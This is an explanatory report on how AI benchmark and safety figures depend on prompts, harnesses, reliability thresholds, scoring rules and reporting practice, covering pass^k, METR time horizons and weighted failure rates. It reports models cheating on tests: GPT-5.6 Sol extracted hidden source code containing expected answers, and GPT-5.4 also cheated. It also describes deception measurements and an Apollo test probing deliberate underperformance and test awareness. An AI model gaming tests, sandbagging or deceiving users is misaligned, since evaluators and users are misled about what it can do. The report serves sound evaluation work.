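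OpenAI also measured how often its models deceive users in coding tasks, but it left out the standard prompt that its products use to discourage deception and chose tasks to provoke dishonesty. The measured rates are therefore probably higher than in ordinary use of its products.

Prompts can change accuracy too. The prompt for AssistantBench, a web research benchmark, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that this instruction lowered the accuracy of models such as Opus 4.1, which sometimes found the right information but didn't answer because they had low confidence that it was enough. This behavior may suit a user who prefers no answer to a wrong one.

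### Updates behind the same name

A company can change the model, the system prompt or the safeguards without changing the product's name. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights behind the same address without notice. Services that pass requests to several hosts may also return responses from versions of the model compressed to different degrees. A customer who repeats a published test a few months later may therefore be testing a different system.

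Small changes to strong safeguards can have a large effect on risk. In the Opus 4.8 browser test, the safeguards removed about 98% of successful attacks. If an update reduced that share to 95%, the success rate per attempt would roughly triple, from 0.5% to 1.6%, with the same model and attacks.

Published documents also change. Nineteen days after Astra's launch, OpenAI corrected its HealthBench scores because a test had been misconfigured, and added results from updated alignment tests. OpenAI also warns that the scores it lists for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch. It has since retired the connectors test on which GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, because recent models score too close to the maximum, so there is no newer score to show whether GPT-5.5's successors do better.

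## How the required reliability and the scoring rule change a figure

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, while a company that lets an agent issue refunds needs every run to succeed, so its chance of a failure grows with each run. The two may also disagree about what counts as a success, for example when a model passes a test by exploiting a fault in it.

### When every run has to succeed

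Pass^k is the probability that all of k attempts succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding in all of eight independent runs. To have a 95% chance of succeeding in all eight, it would need a success rate of 99.4% per run. To have the same chance of succeeding in all of 100 runs, it would need 99.95%.

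Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k with a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline and have to follow the company's rules. To estimate it from c successes in n runs of a task, they use

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The pass^k estimate is the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. Nine successes in ten runs give a pass^8 of 9/45, or 20%. The simple formula raises the 90% success rate to the eighth power and gives 43%. On average its estimates are too high, just as those from the simple formula for pass@k are too low. Ten runs are too few for either method to give a precise estimate of pass^8.

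Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. On the shop tasks GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded in about 61% of single runs and about 25% of the time in all eight. If every task had had a 61% success rate, it would have succeeded in all eight only 1.9% of the time. Some tasks were evidently easy enough for it to solve almost every time, and these keep pass^k up. The true figure always lies within a range:

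(average p)^k ≤ average pass^k ≤ average p

Pass@k and pass^k are easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a paper on how pass^k falls as tasks get longer, labels GPT-4o's 25% pass^8 score "pass@8". But pass@8 is the chance of at least one success in eight runs, so it can't be lower than the 61% for one run.

Failures are easier to manage when they always occur on the same tasks, because a company can give those tasks to people. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore separates tasks that an agent solves in every run from those it solves only sometimes. It also compares settings task by task, because a change that leaves pass^k the same may still have helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

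### Princeton's measures of agent reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics in all:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources.
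- Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, data arrive in a new format or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher when it succeeds than when it fails.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, such as by refunding the wrong amount, and how serious the violations are.

The study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on τ-bench's airline tasks. It used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. Each model attempted each task five times under normal conditions, with further runs for the robustness tests.

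One measure of outcome consistency for a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so an agent can get the top score without ever completing the task. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy gets 0.55. A business should read the metric alongside accuracy or use pass^k, which an agent can't raise by always failing.

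Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy, but the size of that difference depends on the scales. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, so even the lowest-scoring agent had little room to rise. The results for individual dimensions of reliability are more informative. No agent's outcome consistency was above 0.87, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models' confidence matched their average success rate better, but on GAIA it was not noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

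Most agents coped well with tool failures, but rewording a request lowered some models' success rates considerably. The tool-failure result is weaker than it sounds. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software introduces a fault in 20% of tool calls but retries those calls itself up to three times, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026) responds to a draft guide to benchmark testing from NIST, the US standards agency. It asks NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement and to have testers report how much results vary on each task. It also asks that claims distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that act alone. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough if somebody checks its work, but not if its output takes effect immediately.

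The comment relied on an earlier version of the study, which covered 14 models and had a mistake in its consistency formula. The formula gave a score of zero to any task with mixed outcomes, even four successes out of five. The agents look more consistent after the correction, but the case for repeated runs doesn't depend on it.

### How METR reads a time horizon from a curve

A time horizon also depends on how reliable the model has to be. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

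1. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of a task, and uses estimates where it has no reliable times.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the model's probability of success at each task length.
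4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

With t for the human time, H for the 50% horizon and β for the steepness of the curve, the fitted probability p satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(H / t)

When t equals H, the right side is zero and p is 50%. Each doubling of the task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average β of roughly 0.6 on the original tasks, which gives a factor of about 1.8 per doubling.

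Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times as long as the second, or 3.42 doublings. Since log(0.8/0.2) is 1.386, β is 1.386/3.42, or about 0.41. The same curve then gives a task length for any level of reliability:

| Required success rate | Task length on the Opus 4.5 curve | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | METR's estimate |
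| 80% | 27 min | METR's estimate |
| 90% | 7 min | extrapolation |
| 95% | 2 min | extrapolation |
| 99% | 7 seconds | extrapolation |

The 2 minutes at 95% is an extrapolation and is very sensitive to the slope. If Opus 4.5 had the average β of 0.6 and the same 50% horizon, its 95% horizon would be about 10 minutes. The curve has only two parameters, so METR can't fit its upper end separately. In a January post, METR (2026) explains that better results on very long tasks can even lower the 80% horizon, because they flatten the whole curve.

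Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. The 95% and 80% time horizons for Opus 4.5 are near 2 and 30 minutes, respectively. If its success rate hardly changes between those lengths, the length at which it falls below 95% could be far from 2 minutes.

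A poor fit can also affect the 50% horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes, although the model succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. It failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down at shorter lengths.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It said in its January post that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The 3/n rule requires the same number of trials, all without a failure, to put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. Errors in the tasks would also have to be far rarer than 1%. If 2% of the tasks in each range were impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98% in each, so its 99% horizon would be zero.

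A model can consistently succeed at some tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^6 on those tasks would therefore be at least a third, compared with 1.6% if every run had an independent 50% chance of success. But six successes in six runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 61%, so they don't show that a task is safe to delegate.

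Even the published figures are highly uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) has since re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite, so the original figures aren't directly comparable with newer ones.

### How METR counts cheating

A success rate also depends on which runs the testers accept. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

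METR calculated Sol's 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement, and it regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable on these tasks.

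Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, solves it honestly in two, cheats in five and fails in three. Its success rate is 20% if the testers count cheating as failure, 40% if they discard the cheating runs and 70% if they count cheating as success. Testers face a similar choice when a model gives unreadable answers to safety questions.

Each rule assumes something different about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes it would never have solved the task, which may be too harsh, since a model can take a shortcut on a task it is able to do. Counting them as successes assumes it would always have solved the task. Discarding them assumes it would have done as well as in its other runs. For Sol, discarding them also left no data on several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

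The standard rule is the most sensible default because it gives credit only for work the model did. Testers could learn more by closing the loophole and running the task again. They may also need to check the instructions, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

The same problem had affected GPT-5.4, an earlier model, to a lesser degree. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated the model's horizon at roughly 13 hours, and that removing successes due to cheating lowered the estimate to about 6.

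The scoring rule can therefore change the apparent rate of progress. If cheating counts as failure, the horizon less than doubled, from about 6 hours for GPT-5.4 to 11.3 hours for Sol. If cheating counts as success, the horizon grew more than 20-fold, from about 13 hours to over 270. The larger increase mostly reflects how much more Sol cheated. METR judged from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

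### Which figure to use

The 50% horizon is much too optimistic for planning a business process unless somebody checks the work. Suppose a process has eight steps, and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each. It would finish the process only 17% of the time. If a reviewer caught every failure and each failed step got one independent retry, also with an 80% chance of success, this would rise to 72%. The cost and quality of checking can matter as much as the model's own success rate. METR says some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and the curve can't give a trustworthy task length at that level. A business needs to run its own tasks repeatedly and calculate pass^k, counting cheating as failure. An agent that fakes a result may do more harm than one that reports it couldn't finish.

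METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. The human times come from people without a regular employee's background knowledge. In METR's follow-up work, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's internal data, that the 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Four months of data from one company can't settle the long-term trend, but they are a good reason not to base a business plan on a benchmark horizon.

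A patient misuser can keep retrying, so even the 50% horizon may understate what they could eventually achieve. Pass@k and the cost per success are better measures here, although retries don't help with tasks the model always fails, and GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

Risk assessors also have to consider what each kind of cheating would achieve outside the test. Reading a hidden answer file would not help a criminal, but breaking through a barrier that the testers meant to keep closed may be the skill that the assessors are worried about. If it is unclear whether a kind of cheating would be useful outside the test, they should use both the strict and the generous estimate.

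The 50% horizon is a reasonable choice for tracking progress over time because the data determine the middle of the curve better than its ends. Comparing models this way requires keeping the tasks, reliability level and treatment of cheating the same. METR wrote in its January post that the long-run slope matters more than any model's exact horizon, and it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. On METR's fitted curves, this requires β to stay about the same across models. If newer models have flatter curves, 50% horizons will grow faster than 80% horizons.

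METR has continued to change its tests since the estimate for Sol. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The longer tasks should help measure models that were too capable for the old suite, but a trend line that joins old and new estimates is sound only if METR has tested some of the same models on both suites.

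## Ways to report distributions and conditional figures

Testers can publish how results vary, or state each result with the conditions under which it holds, instead of relying on one number. A hypothetical AI assistant that customers use in three ways shows what each method adds. In this example, a failure is any harmful or unauthorised action.

| Use | Share of tasks | Tasks tested | Failures | Failure rate |
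|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Tool use | 15% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Long autonomous runs | 5% | 100 | 15 | 15% |

If the company tests only chat, its headline figure will be 0.1%. That figure is accurate for most tasks, but a customer who buys the assistant for long autonomous runs faces a rate 150 times as high.

### A table of results by configuration

The table above is the simplest alternative to a single figure. Customers can find the row closest to their own use, but every row needs enough tests. The table doesn't show why the rows differ. People give autonomous agents different tasks from the ones they bring to a chat, so the 15% could come from harder tasks, the harness or both. To isolate the harness's effect, testers have to run the same tasks in every configuration.

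Gringras did this in his study of harnesses and safety scores, and proposed a standard table, the Scaffold Safety Scorecard, for the documents that companies publish with their models. Each row is a safety property, such as truthfulness, and each column is a way of running the model. The cells give the share of safe answers. In his example, a cell is green if the harness lowers safety by no more than 2 percentage points, amber if it lowers safety by 2 to 5 points, and red if the loss is larger.

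The colours can mislead if the table averages over models. Map-reduce has a green cell for sycophancy because Claude Opus 4.6's large loss and Llama 4's large gain nearly cancelled each other out. Gringras therefore adds a separate grid for each model.

Each scorecard also has a stamp showing whether the testers registered their plan in advance, hid the source of each answer from the graders, checked the grading and tried other statistical analyses. These steps are useful signs of care, but testers could take all four and still test only harnesses that no customer uses.

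### The number needed to harm

The scorecard translates each loss of safety into a *number needed to harm*, a measure from clinical trials. It is the average number of questions that must go through a harness to produce one more unsafe answer than direct access would:

number needed to harm = 1 / |safe share with the harness − safe share with direct access|

Map-reduce lowered the safe share by 7.3 percentage points on average, so its number needed to harm is 1/0.073, or about 14. Gringras's two other harnesses had much smaller effects, and their numbers are 119 and 133. With chat as the baseline, the invented assistant has a number needed to harm of 53 for tool use and 7 for long runs.

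A manager will probably find "one extra failure in every 14 questions" easier to grasp than a difference in percentage points. The measure has several weaknesses, though:

- It hides the starting point. A rise in failures from 0.1% to 15% gives 7, and so does a rise from 50% to 64.9%.
- It depends on the questions. For map-reduce it was 5 on TruthfulQA and 12 on BBQ, the bias benchmark.
- The formula drops the sign. Map-reduce raised scores on the refusal benchmark by 6.7 points, which would give a "number needed to harm" of 15 for an improvement.
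- It becomes unstable when the effect is small. The 95% interval for map-reduce runs from 12 to 16, but for ReAct, where the loss was between 0.2 and 1.2 points, it runs from about 83 to 500. If the interval for the loss includes zero, the number has no upper limit.

Reports should therefore give both safe shares next to it.

### A curve over attempts or budget

When the varying condition is a quantity, such as attempts, tokens or hours, testers can plot the result as a curve, as AISI did for success against tokens. To do this, they need to record the point at which each run succeeded or failed, not just the outcome.

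Suppose the assistant's long runs lasted eight hours and a failure was equally likely in each hour. The 15% failure rate then corresponds to about 2% per hour, so a 24-hour run would fail about 39% of the time. Someone who knew only the 15% figure would greatly underestimate the risk of leaving the assistant to work for a whole day. But the 24-hour figure is an extrapolation, and it would be wrong if most failures happened at the start of a run or after the assistant had lost track of its instructions.

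The label on a curve has to make clear whether the runs repeat one task or cover different tasks, because "failures over ten runs" could mean either. Suppose 20 of the 100 long tasks fail 75% of the time and the other 80 never fail, which also averages 15%. A customer who gives the assistant ten different tasks of this kind has an 80% chance of at least one failure, but a customer who runs one task ten times has only about a 20% chance, because 80% of the tasks never fail.

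A curve shows how results change as one condition varies and the rest stay fixed, so a product with several harnesses and safeguard settings needs several curves. If the curves for two models cross, neither model is better overall, and readers have to compare them at the point that matches their own use.

### Intervals for tasks, runs and configurations

A margin of error also depends on what the tester wants to generalise to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that testers often report as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all similar questions.

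The average score estimates both, but the uncertainty is different. Let n be the number of tasks and K the number of runs of each. V_between is how much success rates vary from task to task, and V_within is how much results vary between runs of the same task. In a simple case, the 95% margins are

for these tasks: 1.96 × √(V_within / (nK))

for similar tasks: 1.96 × √(V_between / n + V_within / (nK))

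In the example with 20 risky tasks and 80 safe ones, V_between is 0.09 and V_within is 0.0375. The margins around the 15% failure rate are:

| Runs of each task | Margin for these 100 tasks | Margin for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.8 points | ±7.0 points |
| 10 | ±1.2 points | ±6.0 points |
| 100 | ±0.4 points | ±5.9 points |

Repeated runs soon give a precise estimate for these 100 tasks, but the company learns little more from them about how the assistant will do on the tasks its customers bring. Halving the ±6.0 would take about 400 tasks instead of 100. With only one run of each task, testers can't calculate the middle column from their data, because they can't distinguish a risky task from an unlucky run.

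The usual shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, explains that the resulting interval is valid for performance on similar questions but too wide for performance on the fixed benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when there isn't good evidence that they would differ on similar questions. A developer checking whether an update broke anything can use the narrower interval for the fixed benchmark, but a buyer needs the wider one for similar questions.

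Even the wider interval treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population, but benchmark writers rarely choose questions at random. The interval therefore covers questions like those in the benchmark, and a customer's questions may differ.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a *generalized linear mixed model*, a standard statistical method that few AI testers use. In its simplest form, the chance p that a model answers a question correctly satisfies

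log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

The method treats the questions' difficulties as draws from a bell curve and estimates how wide that curve is. It can fit many models at once, so each model's results help estimate how hard the questions are. When Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks, the method gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from plain averages, often with narrower intervals.

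The fitted model also splits the variation into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. NIST gives the example of two sets of questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set is about simple tables of data, and the other is about whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the table questions differed more from one another, but results on each one were more consistent. A user who saw a model answer a particular table question correctly could therefore be more confident that it would do so again.

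Estimated difficulties can also expose problems in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Different questions may be hard for people and for models, or the labels may be wrong.

The narrower intervals depend on the model's assumptions. The invented long tasks form two clusters, one risky and one safe, rather than a bell curve, so a mixed model could give misleading intervals for them. NIST says mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions. Testers should run these checks before relying on the extra precision.

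Neither interval covers a change of configuration. Customers choose how they use the assistant, so chat, tool use and long runs are not a random sample of configurations, and putting one margin around their average would make little sense. Evaluators can treat configurations as a sample when they want to know whether a ranking of models would hold under other reasonable choices.

Gringras addresses this question with a *reliability coefficient*, which estimates how much of the variation in models' average safety scores reflects lasting differences between the models. A value of 1 means the ranking would stay the same with a new set of harnesses and benchmarks, and 0 means the averages don't help predict the new ranking. For five models, four ways of running them and four benchmarks, he gets 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

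His estimates imply that the models' underlying averages have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, while the choice of harnesses and benchmarks adds an error of about 4.5 points. Most of this error arises because different models do well on different benchmarks. Using eight harnesses and twelve benchmarks would raise the coefficient to only about 0.51.

The coefficient also depends on which data are included. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falls to 0 if Gringras restores the answers he excluded. Five models are too few to show whether a combined score is reliable, and the interval is so wide that the score could be nearly useless or very good. Gringras concludes that nobody should use a single combined score to decide whether to deploy a model. This seems right, since anyone relying on such a score should first have evidence that it is reliable.

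### An average weighted by use

A company that needs one number for its whole product can weight each configuration by how often people use it:

weighted rate = sum of (share of use × failure rate)

For the invented assistant, this gives

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 2% + 0.05 × 15% = 0.08% + 0.30% + 0.75% = 1.13%

The weighted rate is eleven times the chat figure. Long runs are 5% of tasks but account for two thirds of the failures. They also account for most of the uncertainty, because the company tested only 100 of them. The 95% interval for the weighted rate is roughly 0.75% to 1.5%. Testing 100 more long runs would narrow it more than any number of extra chats.

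The average also changes when customers change what they do. If long runs grow to 20% of tasks and chat falls to 65%, the rate becomes

0.65 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 2% + 0.20 × 15% = 3.4%

The assistant is now three times as likely to fail on an average task, although the model has not changed. A company that publishes a weighted rate therefore needs to date it and update it as usage changes.

Changing weights can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a new model lowers the failure rate to 0.08% in chat, 1.5% in tool use and 10% in long runs. Customers trust it more, so long runs grow to 20% of tasks. Its weighted failure rate is then 2.3%, twice the old model's, even though it is safer in every configuration. If both models are weighted by the old shares, the new model's rate is 0.79% and the old model's is 1.13%. The 0.79% is the right figure for comparing the models, but the company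 needs the 2.3% to estimate how many failures it will have to handle.

"Share of use" can mean share of tasks or share of tokens. If a chat takes 2,000 tokens, a tool task 20,000 and a long run a million, then long runs, which are 5% of tasks, use 92% of tokens. Weighting by tokens gives a failure rate of almost 14%. A company that wants to know how many tasks will fail should weight by tasks, but a customer who wants to know how much of the assistant's work to distrust may prefer the token-weighted rate.

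Companies know the shares from their own records, but outsiders usually don't. Without any information about the shares, outsiders can only tell that the weighted rate lies between 0.1% and 15%. Rough limits on the shares narrow this range a lot. If long runs are between 2% and 10% of tasks and tool use is between 10% and 20%, the rate must be between 0.59% and 2.0%.

An outsider can also calculate what share of long runs would change a decision. With tool use at 15%, each percentage point of tasks that moves from chat to long runs adds about 0.15 points to the rate, which passes 1% once long runs exceed about 4% of tasks. A regulator or customer whose limit is 1% then only needs to ask the company whether long runs are above or below 4%.

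An average failure rate can't show individual customers their own risk, and it counts a rude reply and a deleted database equally. The company should therefore report the rate for the worst configuration beside the average. It could write, "1.1% of tasks, weighted by September use; 15% in long autonomous runs, the worst configuration tested." The word "tested" is needed because customers may be using a worse configuration that nobody measured. The worst result from many small tests will also tend to overstate that configuration's true rate, because chance partly determines which configuration scores worst.

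### How rarely reports state their conditions

All these methods require knowing how the test was run, which most reports omit. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used Epoch AI's index of general capability to compare the language models tested in 12,668 academic papers on medicine, law, coding, education and science with the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

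Readers often couldn't tell which configuration the researchers had used. In smaller samples covering models that can reason at length before answering, 2.2% of 1,044 abstracts and 21.2% of 524 full texts stated whether reasoning was on or off. About half of the abstracts nonetheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

Missing dates also weaken the audit. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the main result. This gap may be smaller because researchers who record the date also choose newer models, or because the estimated dates are too late. The figures on reasoning settings don't depend on those dates, so they are the stronger evidence.

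Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for reporting which model researchers tested and how. They don't claim that a newer model or better settings would change the papers' conclusions, and only new tests could show whether that is so.

Leaderboards have a similar problem. *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*, the position paper that compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5 Pro, checked 26 entries across 11 benchmarks and reported widespread undisclosed use of extra computing, tools and other components. This pilot was too small to estimate how common the practice is. The paper proposes a minimum standard in which reports adjust scores for the computing used. If that means picking one standard budget, a curve of scores against budget would be more informative.

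### Evaluation Cards

In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) present the largest survey of reporting, drawn from a public website they built to improve it. The website brings together descriptions of benchmarks, records of test runs and basic facts about models. They based its format on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with people who run or use AI tests.

The website traces each score to a specific measurement. For example, "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" becomes accuracy on the advanced section of MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. This prevents readers from comparing scores that share a benchmark's name but come from different parts of it. The website then checks four things:

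- whether the record includes the basic settings someone would need to repeat the test
- how much of the benchmark's documentation is available
- whether the developer or an outside group reported the score
- whether scores from different groups or setups disagree, and which settings differed

It gives no grades, and simply shows readers what is missing.

Ghosh and colleagues applied the cards to 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, every record lacked the plan and the limits of the test. When a developer and an outside group had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings and the outside groups' records contained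 16.6% of them.

These percentages describe the records in the database, some of which come from leaderboards and automatic converters. A developer may have disclosed a setting in a long PDF, and the database may have missed it. A model may also lack a given setting. GPT-5.2, for example, doesn't let users set the temperature. The true share of tests with undisclosed settings is therefore probably below 96.5%, but it would have to be far lower for the problem to be minor.

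The survey's documentation figure needs more caution. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the 28 fields that the cards look for, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the source that supplies many of those fields. Its low score is probably partly due to nobody having written that description yet.

Few scores have been independently checked. In the survey, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 51.9% of these their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error. Even so, a reader who finds only one published score has good reason to ask whether another group would have got a similar result.

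### Cost, overload and selective choice

Testing every configuration quickly becomes too expensive. Three harnesses, three budgets, two safeguard settings and three levels of reasoning effort make 54 combinations. At AISI's average of about $10 for a run with a large token budget, running 100 tasks five times each would cost $5,000 per combination, or $270,000 for all 54. Changing one condition at a time from a baseline needs only eight combinations, or $40,000, but it misses interactions, such as the larger gain from parallel computing when GPT-5.5 also has tools.

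This is a good argument against testing everything, but testers can still state what they tested, because they already have the settings: the software can't run without them. Gringras rates most of his recommendations as low cost and only an additional harness test as medium, although he gives no amounts. A sensible compromise is to test the default configuration, the configuration customers use most, and any others likely to add many failures. For the invented assistant, that clearly includes long runs, despite their 5% share.

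Readers may not have the time or training to interpret tables, curves and several kinds of interval. Evaluation Cards tries to address this by presenting the same record in two views. The default view uses plain sentences, such as a warning that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model, and a research view lists the missing settings. People interviewed for the project were generally positive, but the team hasn't yet systematically tested whether the cards help readers interpret scores better.

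People will quote one number whatever else a report contains, so it is better for testers to choose that number and include its main condition. "0.1% in chat" is almost as short as "0.1%" and much harder to misread. The full table can follow for anyone who needs it.

Reporting more configurations also gives a company more results to choose from. Suppose ten configurations all have a true failure rate of 15%, and the company tests each on 100 tasks. The lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 10%, just by chance. A company could advertise that figure, or fill its table with safe configurations and leave out the risky one.

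The best protection is to name the configurations, scoring rule and headline figure before testing starts, then publish every result. Preregistration also limits choices in the analysis. Gringras found that detecting refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings. He also repeated his main analysis in 18 ways, varying the benchmarks, models and treatment of unreadable answers, and map-reduce lowered safety in all of them. Reporting such alternatives lets readers see whether a result depends on one convenient choice.

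Testers with a fixed plan should still be able to add a dangerous configuration they discover later, as long as they mark it as an addition and leave the headline figure unchanged. A company can still try many configurations in private and register only the flattering ones, but outside testers could make this harder by choosing some of the configurations themselves.

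## Rules and guidance on disclosing test conditions

Guidance on AI testing calls for far more detail about test conditions than most laws do, but it is voluntary. Four questions help to compare the documents: whether testers must state their test conditions, whether the tests must match expected use, whether anyone must update a figure when use changes, and who checks compliance.

### What voluntary guidance asks testers to state

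One of the most detailed lists comes from a company whose own models are under test. In its playbook for outside testers, OpenAI says that standards for evaluating advanced systems should require these details:

- The claim, meaning whether the test compares systems, estimates the limit of a capability or tests safeguards.
- The tasks, in enough detail for readers to see which skills, behaviours or failures they cover.
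- The tested system, including the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards.
- The budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money, with the expected cost per success where that applies.
- The elicitation methods, and how closely the test reflects the broader claim.
- The validity checks, meaning how testers looked for cheating, leaked answers, refusals, deliberate underperformance and signs that the model had noticed the test, and how confirmed cases affected the score.

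The last item can change how a reader understands a result. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by letting it know that high scores might lead the developer to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples and 0% of the comparison samples, which makes the score less reassuring.

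OpenAI also wants reports to include the number of samples affected by refusals. If a model refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves 60 of the other 80, it has solved 60% of all tasks but 75% of those it attempted. The 60% figure may suit a customer who will meet the same refusals, while the 75% figure is a better, though imperfect, guide to what the model could do for someone who got past them.

These details are "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and OpenAI doesn't say who should judge whether a concern justifies leaving a detail out. Nobody enforces the playbook either. It is still a good checklist, because a reader with all six items could tell what most headline figures measure.

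Governments have produced a similar but narrower document through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. The AI Security Institute announced the network's first best-practice guide in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026). The guide is for outside testers who run existing tests with automatic scoring, and recommends that they document the sampling settings, reasoning effort, hosting company and scoring method. They should also report whether safeguards were on, why, and whether anyone tried to get round them. The guide also recommends keeping full logs with the model version, code version and prompts, because a later reader may not be able to interpret the results without these records.

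The network asks that a test reflect the conditions of use "as far as is practical". A test of a customer service assistant, for example, should use prompts and tasks like those of real customers. The guide treats elicitation as necessary even when the aim is to measure typical performance, since a badly worded prompt can make a model perform worse in a test than it would in a well-built product.

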